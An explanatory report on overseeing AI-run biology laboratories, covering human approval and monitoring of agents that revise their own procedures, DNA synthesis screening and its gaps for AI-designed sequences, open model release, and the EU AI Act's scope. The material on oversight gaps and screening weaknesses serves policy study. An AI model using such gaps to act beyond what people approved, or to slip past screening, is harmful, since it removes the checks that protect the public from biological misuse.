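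People made the decisions that mattered most for safety. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that people chose the problem, the objective and the "experimental guardrails", while GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments. The team decided not to let GPT-5 write the robots' protocols, so Ginkgo's staff wrote them all. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and people decided which ones to buy. GPT-5 could choose only how much of each approved ingredient went into a well. Staff also prepared and loaded the materials, and six people helped monitor the laboratory remotely.

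The paper's main text does not mention biosecurity screening, a check for experiments that could help someone cause deliberate harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The omission did little harm here because the protein was harmless and people had chosen the DNA. But the format check covers volumes and layout, so it would offer no protection if a customer supplied DNA for something dangerous.

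### AutoDNA

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University let its agents decide much more. Its laboratory, AutoDNA, turns plain-language requests into DNA and RNA experiments, and the agents write both the procedure and the code that controls the instruments. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the work appeared in *Nature* on 4 November.

A central agent assigns work to other agents that search the literature, manage chemicals, design procedures, write code and run the hardware. They all use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026). The system handles more than 20 kinds of instrument by reducing each one to a few basic functions with plain-language descriptions. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, has one function that sets the temperature and another that starts the reaction. An earlier version of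 the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that without these descriptions the code-writing agent produced only an outline that no instrument could run.

The researchers demonstrated four uses:

- The system tested samples for African swine fever virus with a commercial kit.
- It improved a method for building DNA one base at a time. In the 2025 version, five rounds of changes raised the average yield per step from 93.0% to 97.8%. For a strand of 60 bases, this would raise the share of complete strands from about 1% (0.93⁶⁰) to 26% (0.978⁶⁰).
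- It stored a short message in 78 strands of DNA, then read the strands and recovered the message exactly.
- It found a cancer-related mutation in one patient's sample.

Storing and reading the message took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations. During that time people mainly cleared waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). VnExpress adds that they replaced buffers and tubes and supplied 108 extra pipette tips. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people also built and configured the laboratory, fixed a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The 2025 version describes the workflow as running "without human intervention", which reasonably describes most of the planning but not the physical work.

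Before the robots move, AutoDNA runs the generated code in a simulated laboratory that tracks the volume of each liquid, the position of each container and the settings of each instrument. Suppose a program has to prepare ten virus tests, each with 42 microlitres of buffer, from a tube that holds 400. After nine transfers, the simulated tube holds only 22 microlitres, so the tenth transfer fails and the agent can correct the program before it wastes any samples. In a real case, the simulation caught code that would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the robot had loaded the sample.

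A simulation can catch only the errors it models. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and failures that give no sign among the problems of real biology experiments. A simulation that tracks only volume and position can't distinguish a contaminated tube from a clean one, so an experiment ruined by contamination would still succeed in simulation.

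### Operational safety and biosecurity

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. He praised simulation as a way for agents to test and improve their plans, but warned that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety means that an experiment runs as planned, without damaging equipment or hurting anyone in the laboratory. Biosecurity means preventing people from using biology to cause harm. For biosecurity, Zou mainly recommended screening proposed experiments before a laboratory carries them out.

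The virus test shows why a laboratory needs separate checks. The simulation records that a tube contains 5 microlitres of sample, but it would record the same number whether the DNA was harmless or encoded a toxin. A more accurate simulation would not help, because it would only make the experiment more likely to succeed. Better operational safety therefore also helps someone with bad intentions.

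How much AutoDNA would help such a person is unknown. Turner argues that automated laboratories reduce the practical skill their users need, which makes useful research more accessible but also lowers a barrier to dangerous work. He also points out that the experiments involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and that the paper does not show that a novice could use the system for anything dangerous. But the researchers intend it to serve people without specialist training, who may not recognise a hazardous plan, so someone else has to check plans for hazards.

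### The dispute over human oversight

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that he doubted whether people were supervising AutoDNA closely enough. He said that whoever starts the work is then "not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of the system's designers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated plan for biosafety (preventing accidental exposure) and biosecurity, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

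Chen largely concedes the point, because he describes safeguards the laboratory would need and does not argue that the present ones are sufficient. The remaining dispute is over how closely a person has to follow the work. Lucks objects that the person who starts an experiment can't keep track of it. During the message experiment, the hardware carried out an operation every 64 seconds on average for more than eight days, so nobody could sensibly approve each one. Chen's authorisation steps are more realistic, but they would answer Lucks's objection only if they came at the right moments. The agents revise their procedures as results arrive, so approval of the original plan does not cover the revised one.

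### How much work would approval take?

Tobias and Wahab, who graded laboratories by autonomy, propose that a person approve every plan and program before it runs. How much work this takes depends heavily on what counts as a plan. The table applies three definitions of a plan to the Ginkgo project, which lasted about 26 weeks. The reviewing times are invented.

| What a person approves | Number | Time for each | Total | Average per week |
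|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mixture | 36,000 | 5 minutes | 3,000 hours | 115 hours |
| Every plate | 580 | 30 minutes | 290 hours | 11 hours |
| Every round | 6 | 8 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours |

Approving every mixture would take about three full-time reviewers, and more at busy times. The last three rounds tested about 1,750 mixtures a week over two months, which would have required nearly 150 hours of review each week. Smith and colleagues argue that most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory is materials rather than staff, but hiring three biologists to review mixtures might change that.

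A reviewer would have time to approve every plate, but 30 minutes for 78 mixtures leaves 23 seconds for each. If she had a working day for the 7,809 mixtures in the last round, she would have less than 4 seconds for each, too little to examine them individually. She would also see harmless designs week after week, which makes it easy to stop looking carefully.

Approving the limits of the search would make more sense for this project. Every mixture came from the same list of ingredients, and the DNA always encoded the same protein. A biologist could review the list, the DNA and the permitted volumes before the first round and again whenever someone wanted to change them. The team made only a few such changes in six months, mainly when it added ingredients and switched to a new DNA template, so a few careful reviews would probably have given better protection than thousands of quick ones.

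This approach suits AutoDNA less well, because each request can involve a different DNA sequence and a different procedure, so someone would have to review every request and every substantial revision. Reviewing both the plan and the program also takes expertise in biology to recognise a dangerous sequence and in programming to notice a fault in the code, and one reviewer may not have both. In one test, Wu and colleagues cut the time for exploring different procedures from about 24 hours to under 7 by running experiments in parallel. Waiting overnight for a reviewer would cancel most of that gain.

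### Safeguards that do not depend on reading every plan

A supervisor who can stop the run is easier to provide at this scale, because her workload depends on the number of alarms, not the number of experiments. Ginkgo's remote monitoring staff already watch such a laboratory. But enzymes can keep working in a tube after the robots stop, so the supervisor needs to know which steps can safely wait. She is also more likely to notice a leak than misuse, since a pipette makes the same movements whatever the liquid contains.

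Zou recommends screening at submission, which means checking each request before the laboratory accepts it. At a busy laboratory, software would have to do most of the screening, and people would examine the requests it flags. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 requests a week, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the software flags 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Reviewers would have about 20 requests a week to examine, or 10 hours of work at half an hour each, which is manageable. However, only about 1 flagged request in 220 would be harmful, and a reviewer might go months without seeing one, so the laboratory would need to test reviewers occasionally with invented cases.

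Screening only the original request would also miss changes the agents made later, so new procedures should go through the same check. Zou wants the industry to agree on a standard interface between agents and instruments, mainly so that systems can work in more than one laboratory. A shared format could also make screening cheaper, because the same software could read plans from many laboratories. AutoDNA particularly needs its own screening because it makes DNA itself, so no outside supplier receives an order to check.

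A laboratory can check who a customer is, where they work and whether the planned research makes sense for that organisation. The work grows with the number of customers, so a single check could cover a project as large as OpenAI's. Such checks are harder to fit in when a laboratory wants to give newcomers fast access. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Ginkgo invited several people from a conference to suggest experiments at a demonstration in February 2026. They could type their suggestions into its interface in plain language, and the laboratory was running dozens of experiments by that afternoon. A company can supervise a demonstration like this closely, but it could not do the same for thousands of unknown customers.

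A customer who has passed the check may still request something dangerous, or let an AI agent submit requests that the customer hasn't read. Turner therefore wants access controls and records of who authorised each experiment, in addition to screening. He also argues that developers should test the complete system, including whether its screening recognises risky experiments, because an agent can do more when it controls instruments than when it only writes text.

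A security consortium of cloud laboratories would let companies agree on common screening standards and warn each other about customers they have refused. Without a consortium, a customer refused by a careful laboratory can try a less careful one. Membership would add little work per experiment, and small companies could share the cost of specialists. The main weakness is that the least careful companies have the least reason to join. Companies may also hesitate to share information about customers, whose research is often confidential, and a university system such as AutoDNA might not count as a cloud laboratory.

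### What the law requires

No law appears to require cloud laboratories specifically to screen experiments, check customers or join a consortium. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues likewise found that screening is still largely voluntary. Approval of every plan and program is also only a proposal, though some research funders require institutional review of certain experiments.

Some dangerous work legally requires approval, whether a person or an AI agent planned it. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it handles any of the pathogens and toxins on the government's list of "select agents", and it needs permission for certain experiments with them. China's Biosecurity Law requires organisations to obtain approval for, or register, biotechnology research classified as high-risk or medium-risk. These rules are stricter than any that apply to most AI developers, but they depend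 on somebody recognising that an experiment is regulated. When an AI agent writes the plan for a user without specialist training, there may be nobody able to do this unless the laboratory provides someone.

The ability to stop a machine has the firmest legal basis. European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, although having one doesn't mean a qualified person is watching the experiment. California's law for AI developers can cover the model that designs the experiments, but it puts no duty on the laboratory that runs them.

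## Protein design and its voluntary commitments

AutoDNA makes its own DNA, but most protein designers buy theirs from an outside company, which can refuse the order. The field's safety norms largely focus on this purchase. In March 2024 many of its leading researchers promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, to review the risks of their software and to report concerning research. These promises are voluntary, although new US rules will soon make the DNA promise compulsory for federally funded researchers.

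### From a shape to a sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Each position can hold any of 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test. Designers therefore use models to find sequences that are likely to fold into the shape they want.

*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes models that handle different steps of protein design. Suppose a chemist wants a protein that sticks to a peanut allergen, for use in a food test. She gives a model called RFdiffusion the allergen's structure and marks where the new protein should touch it. The model starts from a random arrangement and removes the randomness in small steps until it has a plausible backbone, which is the chain's path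 through space with no amino acids chosen.

A second model, ProteinMPNN, fills in the amino acids. At each position it estimates how probable each amino acid is, given the backbone B and the amino acids a₁, a₂ and so on that it has already chosen. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these estimates:

P(a₁ | B) × P(a₂ | B, a₁) × P(a₃ | B, a₁, a₂) × …

If the program picks amino acids at random according to these probabilities, it produces a different candidate each time.

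AlphaFold2 works in the opposite direction and predicts a shape from a sequence alone. The chemist can compare that prediction with the backbone she started from, usually by the root-mean-square distance between N matching atoms, where d₁ is how far apart the first atom is in the two shapes:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

In a hypothetical example, a protein designer generates 500 backbones and 8 sequences for each, which gives her 4,000 candidates. If 5% of them come within 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of the intended shape, 200 remain, and she might place an order for the best 50.

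The models generate the sequences unaided, but the researcher chooses the target, the cut-off and what to order. A low RMSD shows only that the models' outputs agree, so only a laboratory test can show whether a design works. Picking the best of 4,000 candidates also favours sequences that score well because of errors in the predictor, just as evolutionary algorithms exploit a flawed objective function.

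A protein design is only text until someone makes the protein. To do that, a chemist translates the design into DNA, with three DNA letters for each amino acid, and orders the DNA from a supplier. Bacteria, or a cell-free mixture like the one GPT-5 optimised, then read the DNA and build the protein. Gene-length DNA arrives in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium. This leaves time to check the order, unlike orders placed by a trading algorithm.

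### What the signatories promised

The commitments grew out of a safety summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. GeekWire (2024) reports that the organisers modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The resulting statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), came out on 8 March 2024.

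According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, over 170 scientists who lead research teams signed the commitments that year. The list had 186 names by April 2025. The signers include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, but two have since signed.

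Signatories make ten promises. One is to buy DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate "industry-standard biosecurity screening practices". They also promise to continuously evaluate what their design software can do and try to find and reduce "all meaningful safety and security risks". The statement suggests doing this before release, and limiting the release of any system whose risks they cannot resolve. Signatories also promise to report worrying research practices, for example by telling the authorities about someone who intends to use protein design for harm.

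The statement sets out no consequences for a signatory who breaks a promise. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce it, and the text contains no procedure for complaints or for removing a name. Each signatory carries out the commitments in whatever way is "appropriate for them". UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) explains that signing does not commit a scientist's employer. A university therefore need not change its purchasing rules because one of its professors signed.

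The promise about DNA is the easiest to check, because a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA. The promise about risk is much vaguer, since the statement does not define a "meaningful" risk or require anyone to publish an assessment. California, by contrast, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The reporting promise names no office to receive reports and includes no protection for people who make them. A doctoral student worried about her supervisor's project would have much less to rely on than a pilot who reports a safety problem to NASA. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, fairly described the commitments as long on principles and relatively short on concrete actions.

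Two of the most prominent signatories, David Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church, had already proposed a stronger measure in January 2024. They called for storing the sequence of every synthetic gene in repositories that investigators would search only in emergencies, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). Such a record would also cover people who had not signed the commitments.

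### A survey, a comment and a workshop

Late in 2024 the US government asked scientists how to handle the risks of biological and chemical models. Curtis and colleagues prepared a reply on behalf of researchers associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop and use protein-modelling software. They also ran a short survey, mostly at a conference in Denmark, and up to 54 people answered it.

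About half of respondents had come across at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Opinions varied widely on whether such concerns ever justify limiting access to a design tool, and most respondents did not find developers' stated reasons for doing so credible. Most felt confident that they could judge the risks of their own work. When Curtis and colleagues asked how they had evaluated those risks, some described checking individual proteins, for instance for toxicity or allergic reactions, but nobody gave an example of assessing a model.

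Fifty-four volunteers cannot represent the field, and many of them probably use design tools without developing any. But people who attend this conference and choose to answer a biosecurity survey are likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The lack of any example eight months after the commitments is therefore some evidence that risk review had not become a habit.

Curtis and colleagues found four cases elsewhere in which developers had assessed a model or reduced its risks. Google DeepMind consulted outside experts before it released AlphaFold 3. EvolutionaryScale removed virus and toxin data from the training set of the open version of its ESM3 model, then measured how this affected performance. As far as Curtis and colleagues knew, none of the four developers had decided in advance what result would make them withhold a model.

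The comment also explains why rules written for chatbots fit these models badly. Testers can check whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, but a design model receives coordinates and sequences, which do not reveal the user's intention. Computing power is a poor guide to risk because small biological models can match or beat much larger ones on some tasks. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exclude all of these models, since the largest biology-specific training runs with a published estimate used about 10²⁴, a hundredth of that.

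Scientists and policy specialists met in Washington in January 2025 to turn the commitments into more specific steps. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes an evening of talks followed by a day-long workshop. Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published the recommended actions that June, in three areas:

- making DNA screening resilient to AI-designed sequences;
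- assessing the risks and benefits of what design tools can do;
- setting up forums where scientists and policy specialists meet regularly.

The third action would help fulfil the signatories' promise to review risks at regular, secure meetings. All three actions are non-binding recommendations. They are addressed to governments and funders as well as scientists, which is sensible because an academic group can rarely pay for this work itself.

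### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has twice surveyed the safeguards on biological AI models. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals of harmful requests and controls on who could use a model as safeguards.

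The 2026 update, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. This time Epoch AI defined a safeguard as a measure that reduces harm, such as filtering outputs, restricting access or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. It counted risk assessments and tests of dangerous abilities separately.

| Share of models with a documented safeguard | |
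|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last row corresponds to about 17 models out of more than 1,100. Only 2.5% of all models had a risk assessment, and 60% of those were frontier language models, which leaves about a dozen others. The definition of a safeguard and the method of choosing models both changed between the two years, so the similar totals do not show that practice stayed the same.

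These figures probably exaggerate the neglect. Many biological models could do little harm, and a model that predicts how well a drug dissolves needs no biosecurity safeguard. In a separate assessment of biological tools, presented at a seminar by the health-security centre ACHS (2026), 51% needed no immediate action and 23% fell into the most serious category. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract information from papers. People checked every safeguard it found, but the process could have missed others, including any that developers never described. Even so, if a quarter of the models in Epoch AI's database needed a safeguard, that would be about 300, far more than the roughly 38 that have one.

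The count is a weaker test of the commitments themselves because it covers all developers, most of whom never signed. Nobody appears to have published a count for signatories alone, and the statement includes no request for them to report what they have done.

*AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, written by Yassif, Teran and Palmer for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, draws the same contrast with language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have usage policies, threat models, evaluations and teams that look for weaknesses. Yassif and colleagues call these measures imperfect but real, and find almost nothing equivalent for biological models, especially the openly available design tools that many researchers use. Part of the reason is money, since universities produce most biological models and few academic groups could pay for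 a security team.

### Checking the request before the design

NTI has developed a way to screen requests to protein design tools. It applies to tools that design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as the peanut allergen. The user has to enter the target's sequence, and the screening software checks that sequence before the tool designs anything.

The software passes the target through a protein language model, which learns patterns from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns them from text. The model turns the target into a list of numbers called an embedding. Proteins with similar functions tend to have similar embeddings, so the software can flag a target that resembles one in a database of potentially harmful binding targets. Yassif and colleagues argue that because the important targets are already known, checking the target is easier than judging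 the finished design, which may not resemble anything in nature.

This partly answers the objection that a design model's input does not reveal intent. The target is some evidence of what the protein might do, but not of why the user wants it. A cancer drug, for example, has to attack particular human cells, so medical researchers have good reasons to enter targets that would worry a biosecurity specialist. NTI therefore suggests combining the method with trusted-access programmes, which check who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such programmes for their life-science products.

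NTI has shared only a very early version, which covers just one kind of design tool, and Yassif and colleagues say both the method and the database need more work. Developers can make the check compulsory on websites they control, but someone who downloads an open model decides which checks to run.

### Screening the DNA order

The field relies mainly on a later check, when a designer orders DNA and the company that makes it screens the order. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that an order reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is, so the company can check both. Software compares the sequence with curated databases of known threats, such as dangerous pathogens and toxins. It may look for similar sequences or for signatures that distinguish a threat from harmless relatives. The company also checks that the customer is legitimate, and it can refuse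 the order or report it. Screening whole experiments, as James Zou recommends for automated laboratories, would add another check after the DNA arrives.

Industry began screening synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists demonstrated the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private organisations developed screening software over the next few years. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards.

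Comparing sequences with known threats becomes less reliable as models design proteins that resemble nothing known. A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, found that screening software missed some AI-designed sequences, and developers then improved the software. Curtis and colleagues want governments to fund research on screening that predicts what a protein does. But they think getting every supplier to screen at all may be more urgent, since better software doesn't help if a company doesn't use it.

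Sentinel Bio, which also funded both of Epoch AI's counts, has set targets for 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and accessible for legitimate customers. Even if the industry met the first target, up to one supplier in five might not screen. The field is also small, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security by IFP's count.

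Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. For a similar reason, Epoch AI shares its detailed safeguard data only with people who have a legitimate interest. In aviation, NASA publishes accounts of near misses, so a report of a confusing runway sign can help other pilots. Publishing a gap in screening could also help an attacker. Biosecurity therefore needs confidential reporting among suppliers, screening developers and the authorities, and the public will learn less about failures than it does in aviation.

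### Whether the law requires screening

As of late 2026, the United States requires screening of DNA synthesis orders only for some buyers. An April 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, but in May 2025 the government ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health agency ASPR. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it will take full effect in October 2027.

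Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The software must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who violates the policy can lose her funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against her whole institution. Signatories with federal grants will then face penalties if they break their promise about buying DNA.

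The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A machine must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This resembles the independent safety channel on a factory robot, because the machine stops regardless of instructions from the design software or its user. The rule applies only to new machines, and 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use.

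Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. The larger gap is that the policy does not cover private buyers. A company that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. A future administration could also change the policy without asking Congress. (A separate federal policy, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes, deals with dangerous research itself.)

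Congress could close the gap, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers. A proposal from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but responsible manufacturers already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay for it too.

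The United Kingdom's screening guidance, published in October 2024, sets out best practice for suppliers and users but does not make screening a legal duty. The European Union appears to have no general duty to screen DNA orders in force, although the European Commission proposed one in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for companies that sell only in their own country.

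### The dispute over open release

Protein designers disagree most about whether to publish their models. The 2024 commitments make openness the default and allow limits only for "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". They also state that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science.

Openly releasing a model lets other researchers reproduce its results, find errors and adapt it to problems its developers never considered. Curtis and colleagues note that some advances depended on access to a model's internal workings, which a website that only returns answers would not have allowed. Open tools also help people build better DNA screening. A small academic group may be unable to run a controlled-access service for years, so a rule against open release could make its model unavailable to everyone.

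Many researchers also suspect that companies use safety as a cover for commercial interests. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code or weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), scientists protested in an open letter. A Google DeepMind employee then announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Curtis and colleagues say this raised questions about the original justification. The suspicion is understandable, but a company can have both a commercial motive and a genuine safety concern, and a delay can be useful if somebody uses it for testing.

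The main argument against releasing models openly is that nobody can recall a published model. A carmaker can update its software after a crash, as Cruise did, but a developer cannot delete copies from other people's computers. Epoch AI also warns that users can sometimes restore abilities that developers tried to leave out of an open model. Bloomfield and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity* (2024), add that voluntary risk assessment will not be enough, because scientists are under pressure to publish quickly and often lack expertise in biosecurity. They point out that society does not rely on voluntary ethics to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus contained.

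A rough calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose that testing a model before release costs science c in lost time. The model is dangerous with probability p, the tests detect the danger with probability d, and releasing a dangerous model does harm H. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

p × d × H > c

If p is 1% and d is 50%, the harm would have to be more than 200 times the loss from the delay. A model that could help someone start an epidemic easily might do that much harm, but a tool for improving laundry enzymes would not come close. For most models, nobody has good values for p or H. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review, found no public tests of whether design tools could be misused, and reported that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. It also notes that a toxin cannot spread from person to person, which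 limits the harm from most designed proteins.

The uncertainty supports testing only the few most worrying models before release. Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Carter and Wheeler, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, propose a shared platform that would give legitimate users access to sensitive tools and spare small groups the work of running their own. EvolutionaryScale instead published a filtered version of ESM3 and kept its largest model private. Under the commitments, the developer still decides whether a risk is serious enough for such measures, and usually gains the most from publishing.

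## What the EU AI Act covers and what it leaves out

Protein designers mostly decide for themselves whether a risk is serious enough to act on. A law that applied to their work could take that decision away from them. The European Union's AI Act covers AI in every sector, but its main safety duties apply to a system only if it meets the Act's definition of AI, falls outside the research exemptions, and counts as "high-risk" because of its use or the product it is part of. Most learning systems in the fields described so far fail at least one of these tests.

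### The definition, element by element

Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. The table applies these elements to the chemist's temperature controller introduced earlier, which uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next experiment.

| Element | Meaning | The controller |
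|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Runs on a computer |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Acts with some independence from people | Picks the temperature itself |
| May adapt after deployment | Can change through use, but need not | Updates its model after each run |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has a goal, whether coded or implied by its data | Seeks the highest yield |
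| Infers how to generate outputs | Does more than follow rules written entirely by people | Disputed |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Decides on a temperature |
| Can influence its environment | Affects something physical or virtual | Heats a reactor |

Six of the seven elements in the Act's definition of an AI system exclude very little. A program has enough autonomy even if a person types in all its inputs, as long as it produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model that stops learning before it goes on sale still counts. The remaining element, inference, matters most, and because of it the Act could exclude a system that adjusts itself after every result while covering one that never changes.

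### What counts as inference

The European Commission (2025) first issued the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines list two kinds of technique that let a system infer. These are machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. Examples of the second kind include expert systems and "search and optimisation methods". An evolutionary algorithm is a search method, so on this passage alone it would count as AI.

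The guidelines then exclude four kinds of software:

- Aids to mathematical optimisation, such as a learned model that speeds up a weather simulation or helps to divide a satellite's bandwidth among users.
- Basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions, such as filtering a customer database.
- Classical heuristics, which find approximate answers through rules of thumb or trial and error. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a preset formula.
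- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The chess program works by searching, and search is on the list of AI techniques. Many years of use is one sign that an optimisation method falls outside the definition. That would describe evolutionary algorithms, but neural networks are decades old too. The test for simple prediction depends on how well the system performs. Taken literally, it would exclude a neural network that forecasts a shop's sales no better than last month's average, until its forecasts improved.

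The most important ambiguity concerns linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods. The guidelines mention them among established optimisation methods, in a sentence that could exclude either regression itself or only software that speeds it up. Banks have long used logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. If regression itself is excluded, a bank that uses it could avoid duties that a bank using a neural network must meet, even if both reject the same applicants.

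The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines as unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published a day after they first appeared. The Commission would reply that it never meant the definition to be applied mechanically. It tells companies to assess each system individually and says that no complete list of what is in or out is possible. That is a fair answer for unusual systems but a weak one for regression, which thousands of companies use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

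### The exemptions for research and development

The Act's current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, contains two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It does not mention universities, so a company's laboratory may qualify too. But "sole purpose" could exclude a laboratory that also makes materials for paying customers. The system must also have been developed specifically for science, which is doubtful for an agent built on a general commercial language model.

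Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edited its own code, would qualify. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a trading firm that builds an agent for its own use loses the exemption when the agent starts live trading. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a robot maker can test a humanoid in its own laboratory without the Act applying, but not in a customer's warehouse.

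Both exemptions depend on the purpose or stage of the work, not on how dangerous it is. A self-driving laboratory that handles explosive compounds has the same exemption as one that heats stable oxides. Laws on workplace safety, chemicals and dangerous organisms still apply, but they were mostly written with human experimenters in mind.

### High-risk uses and products

A system that is not exempt can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Trading, chemistry and protein design are not among these areas.

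The other route to high-risk status runs through product safety law, and it has two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, illustrate the difference:

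- A vision system that stops a factory robot when someone enters its cell is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury.
- Software that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak.
- Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

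Purely financial loss does not count as danger, so this route would not apply to a trading system like Knight Capital's even if trading software were a regulated product.

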